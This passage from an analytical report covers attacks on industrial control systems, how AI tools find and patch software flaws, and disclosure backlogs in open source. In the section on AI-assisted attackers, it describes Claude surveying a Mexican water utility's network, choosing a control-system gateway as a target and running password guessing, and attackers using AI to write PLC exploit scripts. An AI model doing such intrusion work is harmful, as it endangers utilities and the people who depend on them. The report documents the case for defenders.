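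Official descriptions of the damage differ. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July and said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption. But the FBI and EPA had received reports of flooding and of lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. These accounts are consistent only if CISA's "significant" excludes short, local failures of this kind.

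The security company Forescout found no confirmation that the July attackers had exploited any software flaw, and said they could have caused the reported effects without one. It also found 22 exposed Rockwell controllers in the affected cities, 19 of which, judging by their software versions, had a flaw from 2017 that could let an attacker stop them if a particular optional service was running. So the attackers may have had flaws available but not needed them. Rockwell stopped making one of the two targeted models in 2022, so its owners can't expect more patches.

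Shared contractors may have made the attacks easier. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had provided several victims with similar network setups. A contractor who repeats an unsafe setup at 20 utilities spreads a weakness much as a flawed software library does, but a tool that searches code would not find it.

### Attackers with AI tools

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos for help with the part about the utility. Dragos studied more than 350 artefacts, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the scripts, and OpenAI's GPT models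 to analyse the data collected.

Dragos' account begins in January 2026, when the intruder was already in the utility's office network. The intruder, who had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment, asked Claude to survey the network. Claude found a server that linked the office to the control systems, identified it as important and recommended it as a target. It then consulted the manufacturer's documents and ran automated login attempts with default passwords and others chosen for this utility. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had entered the control systems.

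The case confirms part of swIDch's prediction that AI would reduce the expertise attackers need. Claude identified the link to the control systems within hours, without being told anything about industrial equipment. It never reached that equipment, so it did not show that it could operate it. Dragos concluded that current AI models add no new capabilities specific to operational technology but make it more visible to intruders who are already in an office network. Dragos, which sells monitoring, also argues that firewalls and passwords are increasingly inadequate without it, although the password was enough to stop this attempt in Monterrey.

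In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to target controllers directly. Advisory AA26-231A, published as the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers searching for internet-exposed Siemens PLCs with outdated software or weak protection. They used AI and public information to write scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The agencies saw them test and refine these scripts against particular PLC models, log in to controllers that had default or weak authentication, and read and write data on them.

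The agencies call this reconnaissance and capability development. They think the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later, and they list equipment damage and safety incidents as possible results. They don't report that the attackers stopped a process, damaged equipment or used a previously unknown flaw, and they don't name the group responsible. Writing data to a working controller is still serious, because the same access could let an attacker change how a plant runs.

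Patches matter more in the Siemens campaign than in most earlier cases, because the attackers were developing exploits for known flaws. An up-to-date controller would resist those exploits, but an attacker could still misuse it if it was on the internet with a default password. The agencies warn that AI has "dramatically" reduced the time and expertise needed to write working exploits. Dragos' more cautious conclusion is consistent with this, since AI could make familiar attacks much quicker without making new ones possible.

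AI-written code isn't always good, either. In the attack on the Polish manufacturer, the program that destroyed files contained a function that CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote. The function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but was so inefficient that overwriting the whole file would have been faster.

### Counting the cases

The table treats each campaign as one case, however many sites it affected.

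| Case | Physical effect | Weakness | Would an earlier patch have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran (found 2010) | Damage to centrifuges | Unknown flaws, a known flaw, a built-in password, insecure design | No, the main flaws had no patch |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hours without power for about 225,000 customers | Stolen passwords | No |
| Ukraine, 2016 | About an hour without power in part of Kyiv | Insecure design; failed attempt to use a known flaw | No, though it could have protected the relays |
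| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Two plant shutdowns | Unknown flaw, insecure design | No, none existed |
| Unitronics, US, 2023 | Loss of automatic control at a water facility | Default passwords | Only an update that forced a new password |
| Lviv, 2024 | Almost two days without heating in over 600 buildings | Insecure design; possible router flaw | Possibly, on the router |
| Poland, 2025 | Farms out of contact with the grid operator; brief turbine shutdown | Default passwords; possible firewall or router flaw | Possibly, on firewalls or routers |
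| Iranian-affiliated campaign, US, 2026 | Disruption at a few sites | Exposed, misconfigured controllers; probably a known flaw | No, the suspected flaw has no patch |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Lost pressure, flooding | Exposed controllers, some apparently without passwords | Not as far as investigators know |
| Monterrey, 2026 | None | Unsuccessful password guessing | No sign that one was needed |
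| Siemens campaign, 2026 | None reported | Known flaws, default or weak passwords | In part |

In two of the nine cases that affected industrial equipment, Stuxnet and Triton, attackers used previously unknown flaws. Stolen, default, built-in or missing passwords contributed to five cases, and insecure design to at least four. Stuxnet belongs to all three groups. The only case in none of them is the 2026 campaign by Iranian-affiliated attackers, who reached misconfigured controllers over the internet.

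Software flaws were clearly involved in two of the nine cases, Stuxnet and Triton, and may have been involved in three more: Lviv, Poland and the 2026 Iranian-affiliated campaign. Faster patching could have stopped at most two of these attacks, Lviv and Poland, and only if the attackers had no other way in. Earlier discovery might also have helped with Stuxnet and Triton, if defenders had found the same flaws and plants had installed the patches in time.

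These numbers support BlastWave's argument about controllers, since attackers have rarely needed a coding mistake in a PLC. The numbers are less informative about how attackers reach the controllers. Firewalls and routers connect most plants to outside networks, and in both Lviv and Poland investigators suspected a flaw in one of these devices but could not prove it.

### Missing cases and missing evidence

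A count of the confirmed causes of attacks will tend to understate the role of software flaws. Investigators can often check after an attack whether a device had its default password, but they usually need logs to show that someone exploited a flaw. In Poland, the attackers erased the firewalls and damaged the controller they had used to enter the smaller heat plant. The plant's staff then deleted more evidence when they reset other controllers to restart the turbine.

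Some attacks are never recorded. When the turbine at the smaller heat plant stopped, contractors were doing maintenance there, so staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They told CERT Polska only to keep it informed, and its investigators suspected an attack because they knew about the others that day. Without those other attacks, the plant might have blamed the contractors and closed the matter.

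The nine cases also leave out intrusions that have not yet disrupted physical systems. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into the office networks of American infrastructure companies and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The group often entered through flaws in internet-facing network equipment, including some that were unknown at the time. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis. Although it had not yet done so, its intrusions are strong evidence that capable attackers use software flaws to approach OT.

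Publicity can also skew the count the other way, because small utilities may not notice or report an intruder who logs in and does little. If the table counted victims instead of campaigns, the 75 or more Unitronics devices and the July 2026 water systems would far outnumber Natanz and the Saudi plant. Passwords and exposed controllers would then account for almost all the victims.

Software flaws matter more when attacks are weighted by severity. Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Triton interfered with equipment meant to prevent explosions and toxic leaks. Both used previously unknown flaws (zero-days), though they also took advantage of insecure design. A country that mainly fears frequent disruption at small utilities has good reason to start with passwords and internet connections, but one more worried about a rare attack on a well-guarded plant can't dismiss zero-days.

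The pattern fits attackers who do no more work than a target requires. Natanz had no direct internet connection, so Stuxnet's makers needed another way in, whereas the attackers of 2023 could simply log in to a water utility's PLC. If utilities close the easy routes, some attackers will give up and others will exploit software flaws instead. AI could make those flaws easier to exploit, and the Siemens campaign shows attackers already preparing to use old flaws and weak passwords together.

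Only a few observations show what happens once an easy route is closed. In Poland, the operator screens with changed passwords survived, and the attackers tried and failed to log in to the heat plant's firewall. The Monterrey gateway also withstood attack. The wind farm's router was breached even though its installer had changed the password, and nobody knows how.

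## What AI tools find and repair in infrastructure software

Software flaws played a clear part in only a few of the known attacks on industrial equipment, but they will probably matter more as utilities block easier ways to attack. AI tools can reduce this risk if they find the flaws attackers would use and propose repairs that work. There is now strong evidence that they can do this in open-source software, but much less evidence that they can do it in the code inside controllers.

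### How AI tools search and how people check the results

A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs without needing to understand it, so it can run cheaply for years, but it rarely reaches code that only an unusual combination of inputs will trigger. A language model can read the code and reason about what the programmer assumed. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described a flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 found in a library for GIF images. The library's code relied on compression always making data smaller, which is almost always true, and Claude identified the exception. A fuzzer could have run every line of the library and still missed the flaw, because triggering it required a very specific sequence of operations.

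A model can also convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist, so someone has to reproduce each finding. The usual proof is an input that makes the program fail. Anthropic's team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory allotted to it, because these tend to cause a crash or set off a checking tool. Mistakes in a program's logic are harder to confirm. If a login page lets in the wrong person, the program keeps running, and someone has to decide whether its designers meant it to behave that way. Many crashes are useless to an attacker, so reviewers also have to judge how serious each confirmed flaw is.

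To test a proposed repair, the developer or an automated system rebuilds the software with it, tries the input that caused the failure, and runs the project's existing tests to check that everything else still works. A bad repair can pass all of these tests. If it stops a crash by disabling a feature that no test covers, nobody will notice until a user needs that feature. For the benchmark in *CyberGym-E2E*, which includes repairs, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) had experts check whether each project's tests covered the code around the flaw. The experts rejected 26% of the candidates that reached this stage because tests failed or covered too little.

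People write incomplete repairs too. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined 1,507 past flaws in open-source software and judged that in 217 cases the version labelled as fixed still contained part or all of the original flaw. They relied mostly on an AI model to read the code, so the number is approximate. A person therefore usually makes the final decision on a repair. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes, releases a fix only after someone approves it.

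### DARPA's competition in 2025

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching open-source software for flaws and repairing them, with no human help. The organisers chose software that matters to infrastructure and health care and planted 63 flaws in it. They wrote most of these by hand so that the flaws could not have been in the AI models' training data.

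Together the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws in addition to the planted ones. They patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, but none of the six in C programs. C is the more common language for small devices such as PLCs.

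DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, tasks include proving that a flaw exists and correctly judging someone else's report, as well as patching, so $152 is not the cost of a repair. The presentation gives total spending on computing and AI models as $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws that the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real). This overstates the cost for a single system, because several teams often repaired the same flaw, but it leaves out the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems.

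The competition was also easier than the totals suggest. In *SoK*, a study of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Two simple AI repair tools, given proof of each flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33 of the 63. Several finalists' systems broke down partway through, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

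Most of the effort in the experiment went into reviewing the patches. Running the AI models that wrote them cost about $340. Two reviewers then spent a total of two person-weeks reading every patch that had passed the automatic tests, because a patch can pass and still be wrong.

### Results from 2026

Models improved quickly after the competition. *CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. In its main test, an AI agent receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. The best agents succeeded less than 20% of the time at first, and models specialised for software engineering did so at most 2% of the time. In 2026, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reached 85.3% in a run that Ding and Wu studied.

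Ding and Wu think this score is somewhat too high because an input that triggers a different flaw from the one described can still count as a success if developers happened to repair that flaw too. When they accepted only inputs that triggered the intended flaw, the score fell to 78.8%. They also found that the materials for 22.4% of the tasks were inconsistent, for example because the description and the official patch both concerned another flaw. They used an AI model for much of this checking and say the verdicts on individual inputs need independent confirmation. Even the lower score is about four times the 2025 scores.

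CyberGym is a weaker test of discovery, since the agent is told what flaw to look for. The flaws and their repairs are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Shi and colleagues tested agents on the whole job, from finding a flaw to patching it, using 920 past flaws in 139 projects. The agents were good at patching a flaw once they had proof of it, but less reliable at finding and reproducing one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaint that flaws are now found faster than they are fixed, which is mostly about the time people take to check, approve and release a patch. The test didn't measure that time.

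Results from working software are more impressive, but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's developers judged these flaws worth fixing, which makes the number more convincing than a count of unchecked reports. The comparison between the models is less reliable, because Mozilla may have searched harder or had more practice the second time.

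In the first month of Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in their own software. Several told Anthropic that they found flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet services for other companies, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for the partners' total and is withholding most details until users have installed the fixes.

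None of these counts includes the flaws the model missed. DARPA's organisers had planted 63 flaws, so they could tell that the systems missed nine. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contained, so the 271 found might be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Mozilla's belief that defenders can find every flaw is therefore still unproven.

### How often the findings are right

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides the clearest evidence of how accurate AI findings are. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully reviewed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

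The 90.6% matters most to a maintainer deciding whether to read such reports at all, and it is high enough to make most of them worth opening. The 62.4% matters more to someone with time to fix only a few flaws, because more than a third of the reports marked urgent were exaggerated or wrong. Examples include a plant that can shut down a pump only twice a year and a vendor choosing fixes for its next release.

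Anthropic used the May results to estimate that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings would prove to be of high or critical severity. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed findings were as accurate as the reviewed ones. They may have been less accurate if reviewers began with the most convincing findings.

A finding can also count as real without being useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A maintainer may decline to fix a flaw because it lies in code that attackers can't normally reach.

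By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Claude's severity ratings had apparently improved much more. They matched the reviewers' ratings exactly for 88.0% of 1,868 findings. When Claude rated a flaw high or critical, the reviewers also put it in one of those two categories 96% of the time.

Most of this apparent improvement could come from the choice of findings. The 94.2% covers flaws of every severity and several Claude models, whereas the May figure covered only findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The November severity comparison also leaves out false alarms. If we leave them out of the May figures too, reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating in 69% of cases. The November comparison is limited to findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, with priority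 given to serious ones, so flaws that reviewers judged minor were probably less likely to be included.

The reviewed findings made up only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced. Anthropic also lowered some of its published totals in November, after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. Even a careful programme can therefore overcount the flaws it finds.

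### How AI-found flaws differ from others

In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group compares flaws that AI probably found with the rest and concludes that AI is changing the kinds of flaws people discover as well as the pace. The table combines the group's figures, as reported in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Remote code execution means an attacker can run their own code on someone else's machine. The risk ratings are Google's, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the low and medium shares.

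| | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium risk | about 3% | about 3% |

AI tools found proportionally fewer trivial flaws, but the share above medium risk was about the same in both groups. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google calls a flaw high-risk if attackers could exploit it reliably and widely, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacles. A flaw that allows remote code execution may not qualify if, for example, it affects only a rarely used configuration.

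The difference may be due more to the people running the tools than to the tools themselves. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google thinks the main reason is that researchers direct AI agents at important infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. Manual searches of the same software might also have found a large share of dangerous flaws. The sample is incomplete too, because CVE entries have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

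### Industrial code

Some industrial software is open source, and AI tools can search it like any other code. Anthropic's published findings include a high-severity flaw in open62541, a library for OPC UA, a protocol that industrial equipment from different manufacturers uses to exchange data. The flaw has two CVE entries, so counting CVEs would count it twice. AI-assisted review also found flaws in libIEC61850, a library used in electrical substations. Anthropic's list includes several flaws in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices of all kinds.

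These examples show that the tools can find serious flaws in code that plants use, but they don't show how thoroughly anyone has searched that code. Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects by November, but it names a project only once the disclosure period for a flaw has ended, so we can't determine from the published names what share of its work concerns industrial software.

The benchmarks don't help much here because CyberGym and the benchmark by Shi and colleagues both take their flaws from OSS-Fuzz, so they cover open-source programs that run on ordinary computers. For DARPA's competition, the organisers prepared challenges based on FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, which lets such devices communicate over a network. These were the competition's two projects most like the software in a PLC, but the challenges didn't count towards the scores because the organisers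 didn't supply the small test programs that feed inputs to the software.

Most PLCs run built-in software, or firmware, whose source code the maker keeps private. An outside researcher usually has only the machine code, which is harder to read. The tools that detect memory errors are usually added when a program is built from source, so the researcher also loses the easiest way to confirm a finding. The firmware may run properly only on its own hardware. In that case, a lab with one PLC has to test one input at a time and may have to restart the device after every crash, whereas a researcher can test a thousand copies of an open-source library at once. If the PLC uses an undocumented protocol, the researcher may not know whether a strange response is a mistake or intended.

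These obstacles slow discovery but do not rule it out. Markovic reports that a research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's commercial remote-access products. Controller makers are best placed to repeat Mozilla's work on industrial products because they know their own products and have plenty of hardware to test them on.

Physical equipment also makes repairs harder to test. Suppose an AI tool patches a flaw in the PLC at a pumping station, and the new software passes all the vendor's automated tests. The PLC must still read the tank's sensor and switch the pump on time, which in some industrial processes means within milliseconds. A patch that adds a short delay could be harmless in an office program but unacceptable in a PLC. Engineers need to test the patch on the actual controller, connected to real or simulated equipment. That test has to run at the speed of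 the process, so writing patches faster with AI doesn't shorten it.

AI tools may have nothing useful to discover in a controller that is insecure by design, because its makers and owners often already know about the problem. The typical repair in Shi and colleagues' benchmark changed seven lines in one file, but adding authentication to a controller may require changes to its protocol, the engineers' software and every other device that sends it commands.

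Companies that specialise in OT have published few results. When Dragos joined Project Glasswing, it promised to share what it learned about how AI models perform on the kinds of software that run industrial environments. Nozomi Networks made a similar promise. Neither company's announcement gives the number of flaws the tools found, their severity or the number of false alarms. Nozomi separately reported that AI cut its handling time by about 60%, but that figure measures how fast its researchers work, not how well the tools find flaws.

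Both companies planned to test their own monitoring products. Good results would be valuable, but they would be weak evidence of how AI tools perform on PLC firmware, which usually runs on much simpler hardware. Rockwell Automation, a controller maker working with Anthropic, could help provide better evidence. The most useful would be a count of the flaws found in one product line, with an outside review of their severity and a record of which repairs worked on real controllers.

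Until controller makers publish something like this, the best-supported benefits for plants are in the software around the controllers. Open-source libraries are one example, and firewalls may be another. Anthropic reports that a spring 2026 release from Palo Alto Networks, a large firewall maker, included more than five times as many patches as usual. Attackers may have entered several of the Polish sites through firewall flaws.

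## Whether reported flaws get fixed by their developers

Finding flaws in open-source software protects users only once developers fix them. Anthropic publishes detailed figures on how many of the flaws it finds in open-source projects get fixed. It has reported flaws much faster than developers have fixed them. Companies fixing their own code appear to do so much faster, though their figures are harder to check.

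### From candidate to patch

The table shows where Anthropic's findings stood on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | What Anthropic counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produced | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed | Findings that an outside security firm checked | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed | Reviewed findings that the firm judged real | 6,009 | 94% of reviewed |
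| Reported | Findings sent to a project's maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged | Reports that the maintainers answered | 3,635 | 71% of reported |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which the maintainers released a fix | 629 | 12% of reported |

An outside firm had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that these may include false alarms. The 94% accuracy rate therefore doesn't apply to most of the reports.

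Reports are also delayed after outside review. Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them, though the maintainers already knew about some of these.

A report counts as acknowledged once a maintainer replies, even if the reply rejects it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix is out, whether or not anyone answered the report or installed the fix. In the earlier pumping station example, the flaw would be counted among the 629 patched flaws on day 30, five months before the station was safe.

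### Reports and repairs since May

Anthropic first published these totals on 22 May 2026. The candidate figure for May comes from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck. The last column shows each change divided by the 164 days between the two dates.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
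| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% | |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers released 532 patches while Anthropic's reports rose by 3,491, or about 15 patches for every 100 new reports. That was enough to raise the patched share but far too few to stop the backlog from growing. The true number of new reports was higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its November total.

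Many of the reports were also too new for anyone to have fixed them. In early September, Anthropic's ledger of individual findings listed 2,096 reported flaws awaiting a fix and 202 fixed ones, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). If that count was complete, more than half of the reports counted in November were less than ten weeks old. Dividing all 629 patches by the roughly 2,300 older reports gives 27%, so maintainers may fix considerably more than 12% of flaws once they have had a few months.

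Repairs show little sign of speeding up, however. Anthropic's total of patched flaws was 97 in May, 421 by early September and 629 in November, or three to four a day in both periods. Reports arrived much faster in the second period. At the average rate since May, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. They will never patch some, because the report was wrong or the flaw doesn't matter to the project.

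Anthropic also has a growing backlog of candidate flaws that it hasn't yet reported to developers. Garrity estimated in June that the company would need about 2.4 years to report its candidates at the pace it had kept until then. By November it had 32,879 unreported candidates, which would take more than four years to report at 21 a day. Review would rule out many of them, but the models were adding 91 new candidates a day.

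### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the Glasswing programme's results "a staggering failure". Its main evidence is that Anthropic had 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes, up 15 since September. VulnCheck could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and counted more than 1,650 duplicates among the findings.

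It is fairer to judge maintainers by the share of reported candidates they repair than by the share of all candidates. The 217 repairs are 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates, but nobody had told maintainers about 87% of those candidates, so they had no chance to repair them. The unreported candidates do show how far Anthropic's checking lags behind its searching.

The 217 is also the lower of two counts. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by KIberblick, a German website about AI, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard. It found that the ledger has 217 findings marked "fixed", while the dashboard lists 629 flaws with a released patch. The two counts have differed from the start. In September the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, so by November the ledger's count had risen by 15 and the dashboard's by 208.

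Garrity suspects that the ledger is partly AI-written and that people haven't checked it enough. If so, there is reason to distrust the 15 too. But outsiders can examine published ledger entries individually, which they can't do for the 629. Anthropic could settle the matter by updating the ledger.

Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings. VulnCheck misreads these duplicates as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic delayed. Garrity's September analysis has better evidence of rediscovery, since it lists 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

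The duplicates probably wasted maintainers' time. According to KIberblick, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November figure is 3,225, a drop close to the number of new duplicates. Maintainers seem to have received well over a thousand repeat reports that no longer appear in the totals.

The count of 442 CVEs is a poor measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory, and many projects use GitHub's own advisories. Anthropic lists 503 GitHub advisories and 230 CVEs, but one flaw can have both. VulnCheck found more CVEs than Anthropic lists because it also searches sources such as changes to the Linux kernel.

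Both counts also leave out most of Project Glasswing. KIberblick points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without any entry in the ledger. It adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its article. VulnCheck is still right that repairs lag far behind findings in open-source software, but it exaggerates the gap.

### Companies that repair their own code

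Anthropic said in its May update on Project Glasswing that businesses using Claude Security had repaired 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is an average of 100 a day, compared with about three a day for the open-source flaws Anthropic reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's statement about its own systems.

A company that scans its own code doesn't have to find the right maintainer, persuade a stranger that the flaw is real or agree on a publication date. It can also order its engineers to work on repairs, and it already has the systems to test those repairs. People still approve each fix, so skipping human review doesn't explain the difference in speed.

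Neither figure can be compared directly with the 12%, because both are counts of repairs, not the share of discovered flaws that were repaired. Many companies contributed to the 2,100, and their flaws may have been easier to repair than those in a widely used library, where a careless change can break thousands of other programs. The "security issues" in Anthropic's systems may include bad settings as well as mistakes in code.

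KIberblick's own small project suggests that open-source maintainers can also fix a large share of the flaws reported to them. It used AI to search 15 open-source projects, reported all 120 flaws it found, and says the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It credits this to checking every finding and supplying proof before reporting it. It reported an average of eight flaws per project, about the same as Anthropic's seven or eight, so the number per project doesn't explain the different results. But KIberblick may have chosen more responsive projects, and their maintainers may have had more time to fix the flaws.

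A controller maker is in the same position as the companies when the flaw is in code it wrote itself. When the flaw is in an open-source library its products use, it usually waits for the library's maintainers to fix it, though the licence normally allows the maker to fix its own copy and offer them the change.

### The load on maintainers

A suggested patch saves a maintainer some programming, but the maintainer still has to test it. Casey John Ellis, founder of the security testing company Bugcrowd, makes this point in a podcast that ReversingLabs describes. He thinks the hardest problem is getting maintainers to triage reports and test fixes when people across the internet are sending them findings from similar tools.

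Some projects have nobody to fix reported flaws. On a mailing list about open-source security, Collin (2026) objected to a complaint that maintainers were leaving reports of memory errors unanswered, and argued that unpaid maintainers do nothing wrong when they stop doing this work. Volunteers owe nothing to a company that builds their library into a controller, or to the utility that buys the controller. If the company doesn't pay for repairs or make them itself, nobody may be responsible for them.

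The quality of AI vulnerability reports has improved, but projects report different experiences. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, describes the AI reports of early 2025 as "appalling". He says that Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, are as good as those written by people and sometimes better. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes him as saying that an attached exploit is especially useful because an engineer can verify the flaw at once.

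Maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many other products, have had less success. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in July 2025 about a stream of worthless AI reports. In May 2026 he received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview. After hours of checking, the curl team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. VulnCheck reports that the team later published 34 more reports from Anthropic. The team had found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick says these figures rest on a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that it couldn't view.

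If every project rejected unreviewed reports as often as curl did, about 1,800 of the 3,225 from Anthropic would need no patch, and November's unpatched total would fall from 4,458 to about 2,650. May's total, which included a larger share of unreviewed reports, would fall from 1,499 to about 870. The backlog would still have tripled, so false alarms can't explain its growth.

Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the team the work of private coordination. Attackers can read the posts too, so curl is assuming that the less serious flaws aren't worth keeping secret.

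Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a free service that responds to the shortage of human reviewers by sending the models' reports directly to maintainers who opt in. The maintainers check the findings themselves. They can tell the scanner which parts of the code to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. Findings sent without human review have no publication deadline, though one may apply if Anthropic later confirms the flaw.

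Professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged 85 ready to report under Anthropic's usual rules, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and one wrong. These results may differ from curl's experience partly because testers mainly check whether a flaw is real, while maintainers also consider whether the program was ever meant to be safe when used in the way that exposes the flaw. Anthropic admits that the scanner can misunderstand such assumptions about safe use and overstate severity.

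According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It should therefore speed up repairs at these projects and do little for those that are overwhelmed. Selection also depends partly on how many users and other projects rely on the code. This may count against specialised industrial libraries, because their use in closed products doesn't appear in public statistics.

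TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, with grants for patching flaws, automating repairs and developing designs that prevent whole classes of flaw. SecurityWeek specifies that these are credits for using Claude. They can cover drafting and testing patches, but they don't pay volunteers for their time.

### More flaws to catalogue

A flaw that developers have fixed still has to reach the lists that vendors and plants use to check their equipment. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs in 2026 by 9 November, or about 300 a day. *The Hackening Has Begun* (Kedrosky, 2026), an investor's blog post, puts recent monthly numbers at several times their 2025 level and says that about half of all critical flaws ever recorded date from 2026. The standard severity scale had no "critical" category until 2015, which makes that share less dramatic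 than it sounds.

*Disclosed CVEs*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts only CVEs from 21 well-known organisations, to keep out unreliable entries. Its count of high- and critical-severity CVEs for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times that of any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to flaws becoming easier to find but notes that people may also have been looking harder.

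The increase is partly good news, because large software companies usually publish a CVE when they release the fix. This fits the evidence that companies repair their own code quickly. The 21 organisations include Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux project but no maker of industrial controllers, so the figure can't show whether controller makers have also become faster at fixing flaws.

The extra CVEs create work for everyone who has to sort them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a database that adds details to CVE entries, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, but NIST has stopped trying to do this for every flaw. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that NIST moved about 29,000 waiting entries to a category called "Not Scheduled". If nobody has filled in the affected products for a flaw, a utility whose software matches its equipment against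 the database may get no warning and would then depend on the vendor to tell it.

### Shorter disclosure deadlines

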